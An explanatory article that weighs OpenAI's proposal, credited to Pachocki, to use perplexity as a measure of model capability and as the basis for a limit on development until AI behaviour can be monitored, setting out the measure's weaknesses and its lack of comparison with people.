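Pachocki trusts the measure because he thinks most new abilities come from *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. He says later stages mainly bring out abilities the model already has. Benchmarks saturate within a few years, while perplexity has stayed informative from GPT-2 onwards. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough.

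The figures can rank OpenAI's models on this one measure, but they don't show what a given value means. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, made the same point in a reaction that Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. So we couldn't say at any given value that a model has become AGI.

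Perplexity also fails to capture much of what makes models useful. Zvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although they were released almost three years apart. During that time, developers taught models to reason at length before answering, which Pachocki says greatly increases their abilities without lowering perplexity. Scores on GDPval, by contrast, rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

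Comparing companies is even harder because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, and developers other than OpenAI have not published comparable figures. Zvi reports a concern that, even within its own series, OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

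No model can predict text perfectly, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, but the value of that floor is also unknown. The same improvement could therefore be a large or a small step towards it. If log-perplexity falls from 0.76 to 0.68, the model has closed half the remaining gap if the floor is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30.

The proposal could still be useful, because a limit on development can work with a rough measure, much as a speed limit can work without predicting which car will crash. OpenAI also gave competitors useful information by publishing the figures. But perplexity measures only how well a model predicts the next token. It involves no job or finished product, and it is neither a work benchmark nor a set of specialised ones.

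It also lacks the comparison with people that OpenAI's own proposal requires. The first principle in the essay of 30 November is that there should be limits on how smart AI becomes *relative to people*. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be. OpenAI's perplexity figures compare its models only with one another, so the comparison with people would have to come from the "other evaluations", which OpenAI doesn't name.
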